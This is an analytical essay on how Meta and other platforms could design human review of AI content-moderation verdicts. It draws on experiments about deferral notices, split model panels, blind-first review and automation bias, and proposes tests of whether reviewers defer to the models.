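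AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The headline's 90% may overstate the plan. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, describes a target of replacing more than 90% of human review requests for some types of content by the end of the year. That could replace less than 90% of the staff, because the remaining requests may take the longest to review.

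In November, employees told *The Guardian* that the remaining moderators were working in "skeleton teams". Accounts differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some teams still have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs removed half or two-thirds of some groups.

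Even the smaller cut would leave an ordinary team with more cases than it could review. If a team was busy 80% of the time and lost a third of its people, the same cases would take 120% of the remaining reviewers' hours. The platform would have to escalate a third fewer cases to return to 80%. Cutting staff therefore changes the escalation threshold in practice, whether or not anyone has reconsidered how much harm a missed case does.

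The employees said the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. One told the newspaper that it had become much harder to reach someone who could help with a highly nuanced case. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate. The count does not separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones, and it may have grown partly because more people knew where to report takedowns.

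Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations, and that users can appeal. Both sides could be right, because the systems' mistakes could be concentrated in a few languages or in posts whose meaning depends on context. The average is also a poor guide to performance on contested posts, which have no agreed answer.

Such posts can take far more human time than a single review. In one case that reached the Oversight Board in 2024, Meta's automated systems had flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times. Two human reviewers then reached opposite verdicts, and policy and subject experts decided that the video broke no rule. Meta referred the case to the Board, which agreed. Few posts will need that much review, but if each of the 450 contested posts caught by the wide net needed three reviews instead of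 one, the weekly work would rise from 235 hours to 325, and the team would need 11 people instead of 8.

On October 1, 2026, the Board opened an inquiry into language models in moderation, with confidential access to Meta's new system. It has asked the public how to route content, when to escalate it to people, and how to audit the results, and it intends its report to guide the whole industry. The most useful figures it could get from Meta are the share of cases in each language that reach a person, how long those cases wait, and how both change when the queue is full.

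## What should reviewers be told about the models' disagreement?

A reviewer who opens an escalated post might see only the post and its thread, or might also see that the models split, how they voted and why. Most simulations of routing don't account for this choice. They use records of people working without AI, on the assumption that people would judge an escalated case the same way. Two experiments tested that assumption, one with wildlife photographs and one with hospital patients. Neither used moral cases, and both scored people against known answers, so their findings apply to contested posts only by analogy.

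### Two tests of a deferral notice

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often trigger these cameras when no animal is there. A model judged whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred on the roughly 1% where its score was least reliable. The researchers chose 80 of the deferred photographs so that the model was right on half, and showed them to 198 people with one of four messages on each.

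| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The paper gives the first two figures directly, and its averages imply the other two. The notice alone worked best, perhaps because people inferred that the photograph was difficult and looked at it more carefully.

Showing the prediction did more harm than good. Where the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other messages. Where the model was right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points over no message. Without any message, people already agreed with the model on 70% of the photographs it got right, so a correct prediction could improve few answers. They agreed with it on only 45% of the photographs it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could mislead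 more people.

By these figures, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right on more than about 63% of the cases it defers. This model was right on 58% of all the photographs it deferred. Participants may also have trusted it too much, because it got nine of their ten practice examples right.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025, since revised), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the model's scores for all three conditions. The other group saw the same scores, except that the notice "the model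 defers to you" replaced those that were likely to mislead.

The table covers only the decisions on which the model was mostly wrong.

| | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Notice instead of the prediction | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The notice brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as they did with wrong predictions. The rise in missed treatments compared with working alone was statistically significant, though the seven-point gap in accuracy was not.

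Every clinician judged the unaided cases first, so tiredness or haste may explain part of that rise. Experience with AI may matter too. With the notice, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and from 35% to 37% among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

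### Why the two experiments disagree

The photograph task asked one question, so when the AI withheld its prediction, the screen showed nothing else from it. The clinicians still saw scores for other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that a missing score for pneumonia next to a high score for heart failure can look like a sign that the patient doesn't have pneumonia, and that the condition with a score may also come to mind more easily. They had made clinicians confirm beforehand that a deferral meant no opinion either way, so a clear instruction may not be enough to prevent the problem.

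The experiments also used different baselines. Jabbour and colleagues measured unaided performance before introducing the AI. In the photograph experiment, people knew about the AI throughout, and photographs with and without a message were mixed together. People may have taken less care over the ones without a message, which would exaggerate the message's benefit. Overall accuracy also combines missed animals with false sightings, so a shift from one error to the other, like the one among clinicians, could go unnoticed.

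A panel that returns a single verdict of "keep" or "remove" is closer to the photograph task, while one that checks a post separately for hate speech, threats and harassment is closer to the hospital task. Suppose the second panel's members agree that a post contains no threat or harassment but split on hate speech. If the screen shows the two agreed verdicts and leaves the third blank, a reviewer may give hate speech too little thought. The platform could avoid this by hiding all three verdicts until the reviewer has judged the post on each category.

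### Five possible displays

For the example post about "these people", a platform could choose among five displays.

| Display | What the reviewer sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | The post, its thread and the policy | Overlooking a consideration that a model raised |
| Notice | The facts, and that the models split | Reading the notice as a hint about the verdict |
| Tally | The facts, and three votes for "keep" and two for "remove" | Following a majority that depends on who is on the panel |
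| Arguments | The facts, and a case for each verdict | Choosing the better-written case |
| Everything | The facts, with every model's vote, reasons and confidence | Overload, as well as the pull of the majority |

Showing reviewers only the facts best protects their independence. But if the queue contains only posts on which the models disagree, reviewers will learn this even if the screen doesn't tell them. Adding the audit sample of 300 posts to the wide net's 2,350 would make little difference, because 89% of the queue would still be escalated posts.

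A notice might make reviewers more careful, as it seems to have done with the photographs. It could also change which verdict they choose. The clinicians' errors shifted towards doing nothing, which for a moderator would mean keeping the post. Nobody has tested whether moderators would shift the same way or would instead take escalation as a sign that something is wrong with the post and remove it.

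The wording of the notice can also mislead reviewers. "The models could not decide" suggests that the post is hard, even though each model may have been certain. For a panel like the one in the example, whose copies differ only in their instructions, an accurate notice would be something like "the verdict depends on how much weight you give to free expression and to preventing harm".

### How people respond to conflicting advice

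The closest evidence on a bare tally comes from *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), in which 428 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer, which was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, and some also saw another person's answer. Neither answer came with reasons, so when the two conflicted, participants saw only a one-to-one split.

The paper's statistical model implies the following rates for a typical person and review.

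| | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Second opinion that contradicted the AI | 67–73% | 49–59% |

A conflicting second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. The drop was larger when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right three times as often, so overall accuracy did not improve. People also took longer to decide, except when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. In a second experiment, with 516 people, the effects were similar when the researchers attributed the second opinion to another AI. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four versions.

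The trade-off might be better for escalated cases that have a right answer. If a three-to-two majority is right little more than half the time, making reviewers doubt it does less harm than making them doubt an AI that is right 75% of the time.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested larger panels. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They then read the answers and reasons of one, three or five AIs and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time. The table shows how often people in the five-AI groups switched to the panel's majority after first disagreeing with it.

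| Panel's vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

One dissenting AI reduced the majority's influence on people, especially in the reoffending and dating tasks, and two reduced it much further. People's accuracy still improved on all three tasks when they saw a four-to-one vote, but a three-to-two vote didn't improve it on any of them, and confidence fell significantly on income and reoffending. The router in the example escalates only three-to-two votes, so its reviewers would always get the kind of advice that helped least.

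Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too many conflicting opinions. Two-to-one votes from the three-AI panel improved accuracy on every task, which suggests that a few opinions are easier to use than many. The loss of confidence is harder to judge in moral cases, because a reviewer who was sure that a post should stay up, and becomes less sure after reading the case for removal, may now understand the dispute better.

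These participants saw every AI's answer and reasons, so the experiment is better evidence about the "everything" display than about the tally. A tally alone would be quicker to read, but the reviewer couldn't tell whether the majority had a good reason. And since changing one copy's instructions could reverse the vote, a reviewer who gives weight to the count also gives weight to the designer's choices.

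### Arguments for both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared several displays by giving 80 online workers 20 factual claims each, which other people had written to be hard to check. Some workers saw ChatGPT's answer with an explanation, some saw its arguments for both answers, and some saw passages from Wikipedia. The columns below separate the claims by whether ChatGPT's single answer was right.

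| Display | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One answer, explained | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one explained answer | 87% | 43% |

Showing people arguments for both answers protected them from ChatGPT's mistakes but made its correct answers less useful. If these rates held elsewhere, showing both sides would be better than showing the AI's single answer whenever that answer was right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, but when models disagree, the majority verdict could well be right less than 60% of the time.

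The passages are the closest equivalent to showing only the facts, and they did about as well as the two-sided arguments. People took longer with them, at 2.5 minutes per claim compared with 1.0 for the single explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people judged it correctly 54% of the time with the passages alone and 43% with both the passages and the explanation, so adding the explanation seemed to remove some of the passages' protection against ChatGPT's errors. This is a reason to be wary of showing reviewers everything, although the groups had only 16 people each.

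When people explained how they had used the two-sided arguments, 42% of the explanations were based on which side was more convincing. Another 27% relied on both sides giving the same answer, which happened because the 2023 model sometimes conceded the point it was supposed to oppose. Newer models would probably do this less often and argue the wrong side more persuasively. That is dangerous when the question is factual, but a reviewer judging a contested post needs a strong case for each side, as long as neither invents facts about the post or the policy.

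Other research suggests that the form of the arguments matters. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why an AI's choice was better than an alternative. People followed the AI's mistakes about as often as they did with ordinary one-sided explanations. The contrastive explanations mentioned both options but argued for only one. In moderation, an explanation of why the majority of models rejected the minority's view would have the same flaw.

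Debates with an advocate for each side have done better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after advice from one, even when they already held strong beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports a benefit to human judges. Strong prior beliefs make these studies more relevant to moral disputes than work on film reviews, but a judgment can be corrected only if there is a correct answer, and a morally contested case may not have one.

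A platform could build the two arguments from the panel's existing justifications. Each of Wawer and Chudziak's copies gives an interpretation of the post, the considerations that matter, how they trade off, and a conclusion with a level of confidence. The platform could merge the reasons on each side into one argument and leave out the confidence levels. If it showed all five justifications separately, reviewers could count them to work out the tally. The two arguments should be about the same length and appear in random order.

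Equal treatment can also mislead, because some routers escalate unanimous cases when the risk of harm is high. In those cases, a model would have to invent the opposing argument, and a post that the whole panel would remove could look like an even dispute. The notice should instead give the actual reason for escalation and include an opposing argument only if a panel member made it.

### Recording a verdict before seeing the models'

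A platform can combine blind review with the models' reasons. The reviewer can read the post, its thread and the policy, and record a verdict with a short reason before seeing the models' output. The reviewer can then revise the verdict, and the platform keeps both versions.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this sequence with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately and eight saw it after recording their own diagnoses. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The difference came mostly from findings not critical to the animal's health, since on critical ones the figures were 67% and 65%.

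Radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which the two disagreed. This protected them from some of the AI's mistakes but also led them to reject some good advice. Overall accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's diagnosis immediately and 90% for those who saw it later, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was more accurate than either group.

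A larger medical trial also found little difference between having the AI give its opinion first and having the clinician do so. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked with a system that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that was not significant, compared with 75% with the usual resources. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), summarising earlier studies, reports that people decide faster and more confidently when the AI goes first but follow more of its mistakes, while experts who go first tend to ignore advice even when the AI is more accurate.

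People can still be influenced after recording a verdict. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all answered before seeing the panel, and most still switched when it unanimously disagreed with them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates before seeing an AI's. They gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it, and it influenced them more under time pressure. Perhaps it is easier to move an estimate halfway towards advice than to reverse a yes-or-no diagnosis. If so, a moderator choosing between "keep" and "remove" would behave more like the radiologists, though a long queue would add time pressure.

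In moral cases, the sequence also has an advantage that doesn't depend on accuracy. The first verdict records what a person thought without the models' influence, so it can be used as a label for calibration and audits. Comparing it with the second shows how often the models' arguments change people's minds, and in which direction. If revisions nearly always moved towards "keep", the platform would have reason to check whether its arguments for "keep" were better written. The platform can use the second verdict to decide what happens to the post and add only the first to the training data.

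On present evidence, a reasonable default for contested posts is to show reviewers the facts first, with a neutral notice that the models disagreed if reviewers would guess this anyway. After recording a verdict, reviewers could read one argument for each side, without being told how many models took each side. Each part has some support from factual tasks, but nobody has tested the combination on moral ones.

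How much time the sequence adds depends on what it is compared with. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order, although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. But both groups looked at the AI's output. Compared with showing only the facts, the sequence adds the time needed to read the arguments and reconsider. In the running example, the wide net's eight reviewers have only five spare hours a week between them. One extra minute per post would add 39 hours, and the platform would need ten reviewers.

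Making the arguments optional would take less time. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, 336 people could request a second opinion instead of always seeing one, and having the option did not lengthen their decisions. Those who used it at least once followed fewer of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. If the eight reviewers opened the arguments on one post in ten, the extra minute per post would add about four hours of work a week, which they could only just fit in. But reviewers who feel certain have little reason to open the arguments, even if they feel certain because they have considered only one side.

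## Do reviewers judge for themselves or approve what the models suggest?

A moderator who agrees with the panel's majority on 82% of posts may be judging each post carefully or approving verdicts without much thought. Suppose the majority and a moderator who never sees its verdict are each right about 90% of posts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of posts and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% even though neither has influenced the other.

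High agreement alone is therefore no evidence of rubber-stamping. A platform has to find out whether the moderator would have decided differently after seeing a different verdict or none.

### Three tests of the models' influence

The simplest test is for the platform to send the same posts to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and show the panel's verdict to only one, leaving the other to review blind. If reviewers agree with the panel 73% of the time when they see its verdict and 54% of the time when they don't, seeing it raised agreement by 19 points.

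A platform can also plant wrong suggestions and count how many reviewers approve them. It should include correct suggestions too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would seem attentive. This test requires posts with an undisputed answer, so it measures alertness and reveals little about how reviewers treat contested posts.

For contested posts, the platform can randomly vary which verdict the screen shows as the majority. If 60% of reviewers choose "remove" when it is shown as the majority verdict and 40% choose it when it is shown as the minority verdict, the display has shifted their choices by 20 percentage points. The platform can measure this shift without knowing which verdict was right. The shift is also twice the difference between how often these reviewers agree with the displayed majority (60%) and how often they would agree if they ignored it (50%).

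All three tests measure influence, which includes more than rubber-stamping. A reviewer may change a verdict because the panel raised something the reviewer had missed. Deference is the more likely explanation if the panel sways reviewers as much when its reasons are poor or missing as when they are good.

### Written reasons and subjective judgments

The 54% and 73% come from *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Harvard Business School. In it, 228 people screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Seventy-two of the screeners were experts connected with the organisers, and the rest were students or recent graduates. They passed or failed each entry on five criteria, with a countdown of two and a half minutes. Depending on the condition, they worked without AI, saw GPT-4's recommendation, or saw the recommendation with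 written reasons.

The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Not shown | Shown | Shown with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

GPT-4's reasons made a clear difference only on subjective criteria, where they increased the effect of its recommendation from 20 points to 32. GPT-4 had swayed evaluators least on these criteria when it gave no reasons. Recommendations to fail that came without reasons reversed a net 56% of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against them on factual criteria, but only 27% on subjective criteria. Adding reasons raised the subjective figure to 42%. Experts followed recommendations to fail about as readily as non-experts did.

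Some of those recommendations depended on a cutoff that Lane and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 passed an entry on a criterion only if its stated confidence was at least 75%. They chose that figure to match the organisers' aim of eliminating more than half of the entries. A lower cutoff would have turned some failures into passes, and evaluators would presumably have followed many of those too.

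*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the experiment, reports that evaluators made better decisions with AI than without it, so following GPT-4 was not necessarily a mistake. But the written reasons made evaluators agree with the AI more often without further improving their decisions, which looks more like deference than learning. The researchers also warn that reasons may lead people to reject promising but unconventional entries. Satire that imitates what it mocks could face a similar risk in content moderation.

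### When reviewers can check the reasons

Deference may be less of a problem when reviewers can verify the AI's claims. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for debt collection cases in which the defendant has not responded. If the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements, the court can rule against the defendant by default. For each of seven requirements, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the relevant passages from the case files.

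The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant, and each student reviewed 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The paper's figures for accuracy, averaged over the seven requirements, are about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant.

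A student who approved every recommendation would have been correct about 93% of the time, so those averages do not rule out rubber-stamping. But when Worledge and colleagues looked only at the wrong recommendations, they found that students corrected most of them and accepted a few on cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly. The assistant therefore caused some automation bias, but its correct recommendations prevented more errors than its wrong ones caused.

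The court's own decisions made without this assistant are a better example of rubber-stamping. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In one sample, the court granted all 92 requests for default judgment, although the researchers found defects in six that should have led to rejection. A platform should therefore compare assisted reviewers with how people actually perform without AI, which may be far from careful judgment.

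Quotations helped because the answers were in the case files, where a passage can show, for example, when someone last made a payment on a debt. But a reviewer can't learn from a passage in a thread how much weight free expression deserves.

### Planted mistakes

Even on factual tasks, people may fail to catch a wrong suggestion for reasons other than deference. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports, but that the researchers had chosen themselves. Each participant checked ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven had wrong figures, so approving everything would have scored 43%. Average accuracy was between 66% and 68%.

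| Planted mistake | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Altered digits or an invented number | 82% |
| A figure for the wrong year or type of emission | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

Many participants seem to have misunderstood the rules rather than merely deferred to the AI, although the last row looks like automation bias. In another table, just 21% of people accepted a correct figure that they could recognise as correct only if they understood a technical distinction. People who were merely deferring would have approved it. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so we can't tell whether the AI's figures made the misunderstanding worse.

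Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra work discourages corrections. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. It also rejected fewer correct ones, so its overall accuracy was no lower.

If moderators had to write a reason only when they disagreed with the majority of the panel of models, agreeing would be the easier choice, so a platform should ask for a reason either way.

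A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong. People's attitude to AI predicted their performance best. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. If only people who like AI apply for a reviewing job, the platform may get less scrutiny than it expects.

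Neither the court study nor the emissions study shows whether people would have deferred as much to a human colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work with a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

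When the fair grade was 8, the teachers' grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 supposedly came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it supposedly came from an AI. Leaving the grade at 5 would have been an error of 3 points, so the teachers corrected about half of the error under either label. In the paper's regression, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under the colleague label. When the fair grade was 2, the label made no statistically clear difference.

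The teachers therefore gave an AI more benefit of the doubt when it was too strict but not when it was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how able and responsible teachers thought the grader was. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers asked for these opinions after the teachers had graded and did not vary them experimentally. If moderators behaved similarly, they would be more likely to let a wrongful removal stand if it came from an AI than from a colleague. The grading study gives no reason to expect the same for posts wrongly left up.

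### Ignoring and overriding good advice

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and give an AI too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants could see GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated. Someone who always follows the AI chooses the more probable answer and will be right with that probability. For instance, if the estimate is 5%, answering "false" will be right 95% of the time.

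When the AI was confident, people were right less often than it was, so they would have done better by following it. They also put in less effort in these cases. Both findings can be true because someone can investigate less and still trust their own conclusion too much. Agarwal and colleagues found that overconfidence in their own information explained almost all of people's tendency to give the AI too little weight, and distrust of the AI explained very little.

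Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, a person's own search is right 70% of the time, and the two disagree. The odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the AI's answer and 7 to 3 in favour of the person's. If their errors are independent, combining these odds gives the AI about an 89% chance of being right. But a person who believes their own search is right 97% of the time will override the AI.

The best policy in this experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the rest to people. Showing people the AI's probability on those cases added almost nothing to accuracy. These results support using uncertainty to route factual cases, and suggest that hiding the AI's assessment from reviewers would reduce accuracy very little. The benefit of human help shrinks as models improve. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy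 would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving them all to the AI.

A trial at Yale suggests that people can also limit the quality of AI-assisted office work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks, such as revising a financial report. Some worked alone, and the others could use one of 13 language models. Professional graders scored the results out of 7. Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 and made people faster. Models trained with more computing power did better work on their own, but people using them did no better than people using models trained with less.

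Fuqua (2026) reports in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* that people's work in the trial averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, while the strongest models working alone scored above 6 on analytical tasks. Fuqua concludes that people edited excellent drafts back towards average human quality.

That may have happened, but we can't tell from the grades alone. Participants used a chatbot, and nobody gave them the model's best attempt to approve. Some may have written poor prompts or asked for help with only part of a task. They also had little financial reason to aim for top marks, because a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a 7. Merali suggests that people stopped once the work seemed good enough.

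Two studies of editing provide more direct evidence. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people revised abstracts written by humans and by AI, averaging about 300 edits per abstract. Revision helped weak passages most and tended to make the best ones worse. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians edited a medical AI's notes and plans. Their edits generally worsened the choice of investigations, where the AI was already strong, but improved the follow-up advice. Independent evaluators found that the physicians had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

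A moderator who chooses between two verdicts has fewer ways to make a good result worse, but unnecessary overrides can still reduce accuracy. Suppose the panel's majority is right about 90% of posts and a reviewer reverses 15% of its verdicts at random. Accuracy falls to 78%, because most of the reversed verdicts were right. If the majority is right only 60% of the time, as it might be on a close vote, the same reversals lower accuracy to 57%. Careless overrides therefore reduce accuracy less when the models split, at least in cases that have a right answer.

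### Moral advice

Researchers can measure an AI's influence on people's answers to a moral dilemma by varying which side its advice takes. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave 767 Americans a trolley dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save five. Before answering, each participant read a statement written by ChatGPT arguing for or against the sacrifice.

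Participants tended to agree with whichever argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet about 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. Moderators would therefore probably underestimate the panel's influence on them if asked.

In *ChatGPT's Advice Drives Moral Judgments With or Without Justification* (2025), the same researchers found that people followed advice without reasons about as readily as advice with them. The researchers suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. In the Harvard study, by contrast, reasons increased the AI's influence on subjective criteria. The tasks may explain the difference, since a trolley dilemma has two familiar options, while a competition entry has many details that an explanation can draw attention to.

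An experiment on parole comes closer to a real decision. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to people in profiles adapted from real criminal records. In one part, the screen also showed an AI recommendation. The researchers had invented these recommendations so that half were to grant parole and half to deny it, both for people who had later reoffended and for people who had not.

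Participants agreed with the AI's recommendations 58.85% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. They were therefore about 18 points more likely to choose an option when the AI recommended it than when it recommended the other one. Their accuracy barely changed, at 59.4% with the AI and 60.2% without it, because the advice was wrong as often as it was right. In another part of the study, participants also saw a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, and agreement was 56.61%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

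The evidence for the paper's main claim, that these charts made people's decisions fairer, is weak. The average difference between participants' accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 27 points without AI to 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts. But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and chance differences shrink as the number of decisions grows. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time would show average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance alone. The unequal numbers of decisions therefore seem to have mattered, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the study that they would not.

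The measured effect of the recommendations does not depend on that comparison. But the study measured it in non-experts who had no responsibility for the outcome, and scored parole decisions by whether the person later reoffended. A real parole decision also involves moral questions, such as how much risk the public should bear so that someone can go free.

### What changes when the models split

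In each of these experiments, people saw one recommendation or argument, which they could accept or reject. A reviewer who sees a split panel has no single suggestion to approve. When there are only two possible verdicts, the reviewer's choice will always match at least one model's, so "agreement with the AI" measures nothing. The platform needs a narrower measure, such as whether reviewers choose the majority's verdict more often when they can see the models' verdicts than when they can't.

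Reviewers have more reason to look closely when the models disagree. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Cachon on how good AI weakens the incentive to check it, because careful work rarely finds a mistake. If a review takes 6 minutes and the models are wrong once in 100 posts, a reviewer finds one error every 10 hours. If the models split and the majority is wrong on four posts in ten, the reviewer finds one every 15 minutes. This incentive weakens if most escalations are false alarms, which also overload reviewers.

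But when the models split, a reviewer can still choose the majority's verdict without thinking. A narrow majority probably has less influence than a unanimous panel, as it did in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. On the example post, though, following the majority would still mean following the designers' choice of instructions.

Reviewers may also count the same evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with radiologists, that AI predictions did not improve performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same image. According to Wharton, this double-counting made performance worse when the AI was uncertain.

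Similarly, a moderator who finds the phrase "these people" threatening may feel more certain after learning that two models voted to remove the post. But if the models reacted to the same phrase, their votes add little evidence. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. Such a system might find earlier posts that show the moderator who "these people" are.

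If the platform hides the tally and shows an argument for each side, reviewers may follow the better-written argument instead of the majority. Lane and colleagues found that reasons drew more agreement when they were more persuasive and when they fitted together across the criteria. A model may write more smoothly about free expression than about harm simply because it has seen more polished examples, so fluency is a poor guide in a moral dispute.

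A platform can test whether polished writing sways reviewers by preparing a plain and a polished version of each side's argument, then randomly choosing which side gets the polished one. If reviewers choose "remove" 55% of the time when the argument for removal is polished and 45% when the opposing argument is, the writing has shifted the result by 10 percentage points. The platform should check that polishing has not added a new reason, because the result would then reflect a difference in content as well as style.

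Seeing any verdict may also discourage reviewers from admitting that they cannot tell. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which the share of people willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% when AI advice was available. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. People in this test trusted wrong answers, so the results do not show that AI advice usually does this much harm. But "I don't know" is the right response to an unclear post, so a platform should offer it alongside "keep" and "remove", and check whether reviewers use it less after seeing the panel's output.

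### Running the tests on a platform

A platform can randomly vary the majority that reviewers see, without lying to them, by choosing which models to display from a larger panel. If seven models split four to three, the platform can show five of them, chosen so that three favour "keep" or so that three favour "remove". Both displays are accurate as long as the platform tells reviewers that they are seeing five of the seven. The platform should run the test on posts it has already decided, so that the experiment does not affect what happens to anyone's post.

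To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, a platform needs about 95 reviews with each display. A 5-point effect requires about 1,560 with each, or more than 3,100 in total. The wide net in the running example produces 2,350 reviews a week, so the platform could detect the larger effect within days but would need more than a week to detect the smaller one.

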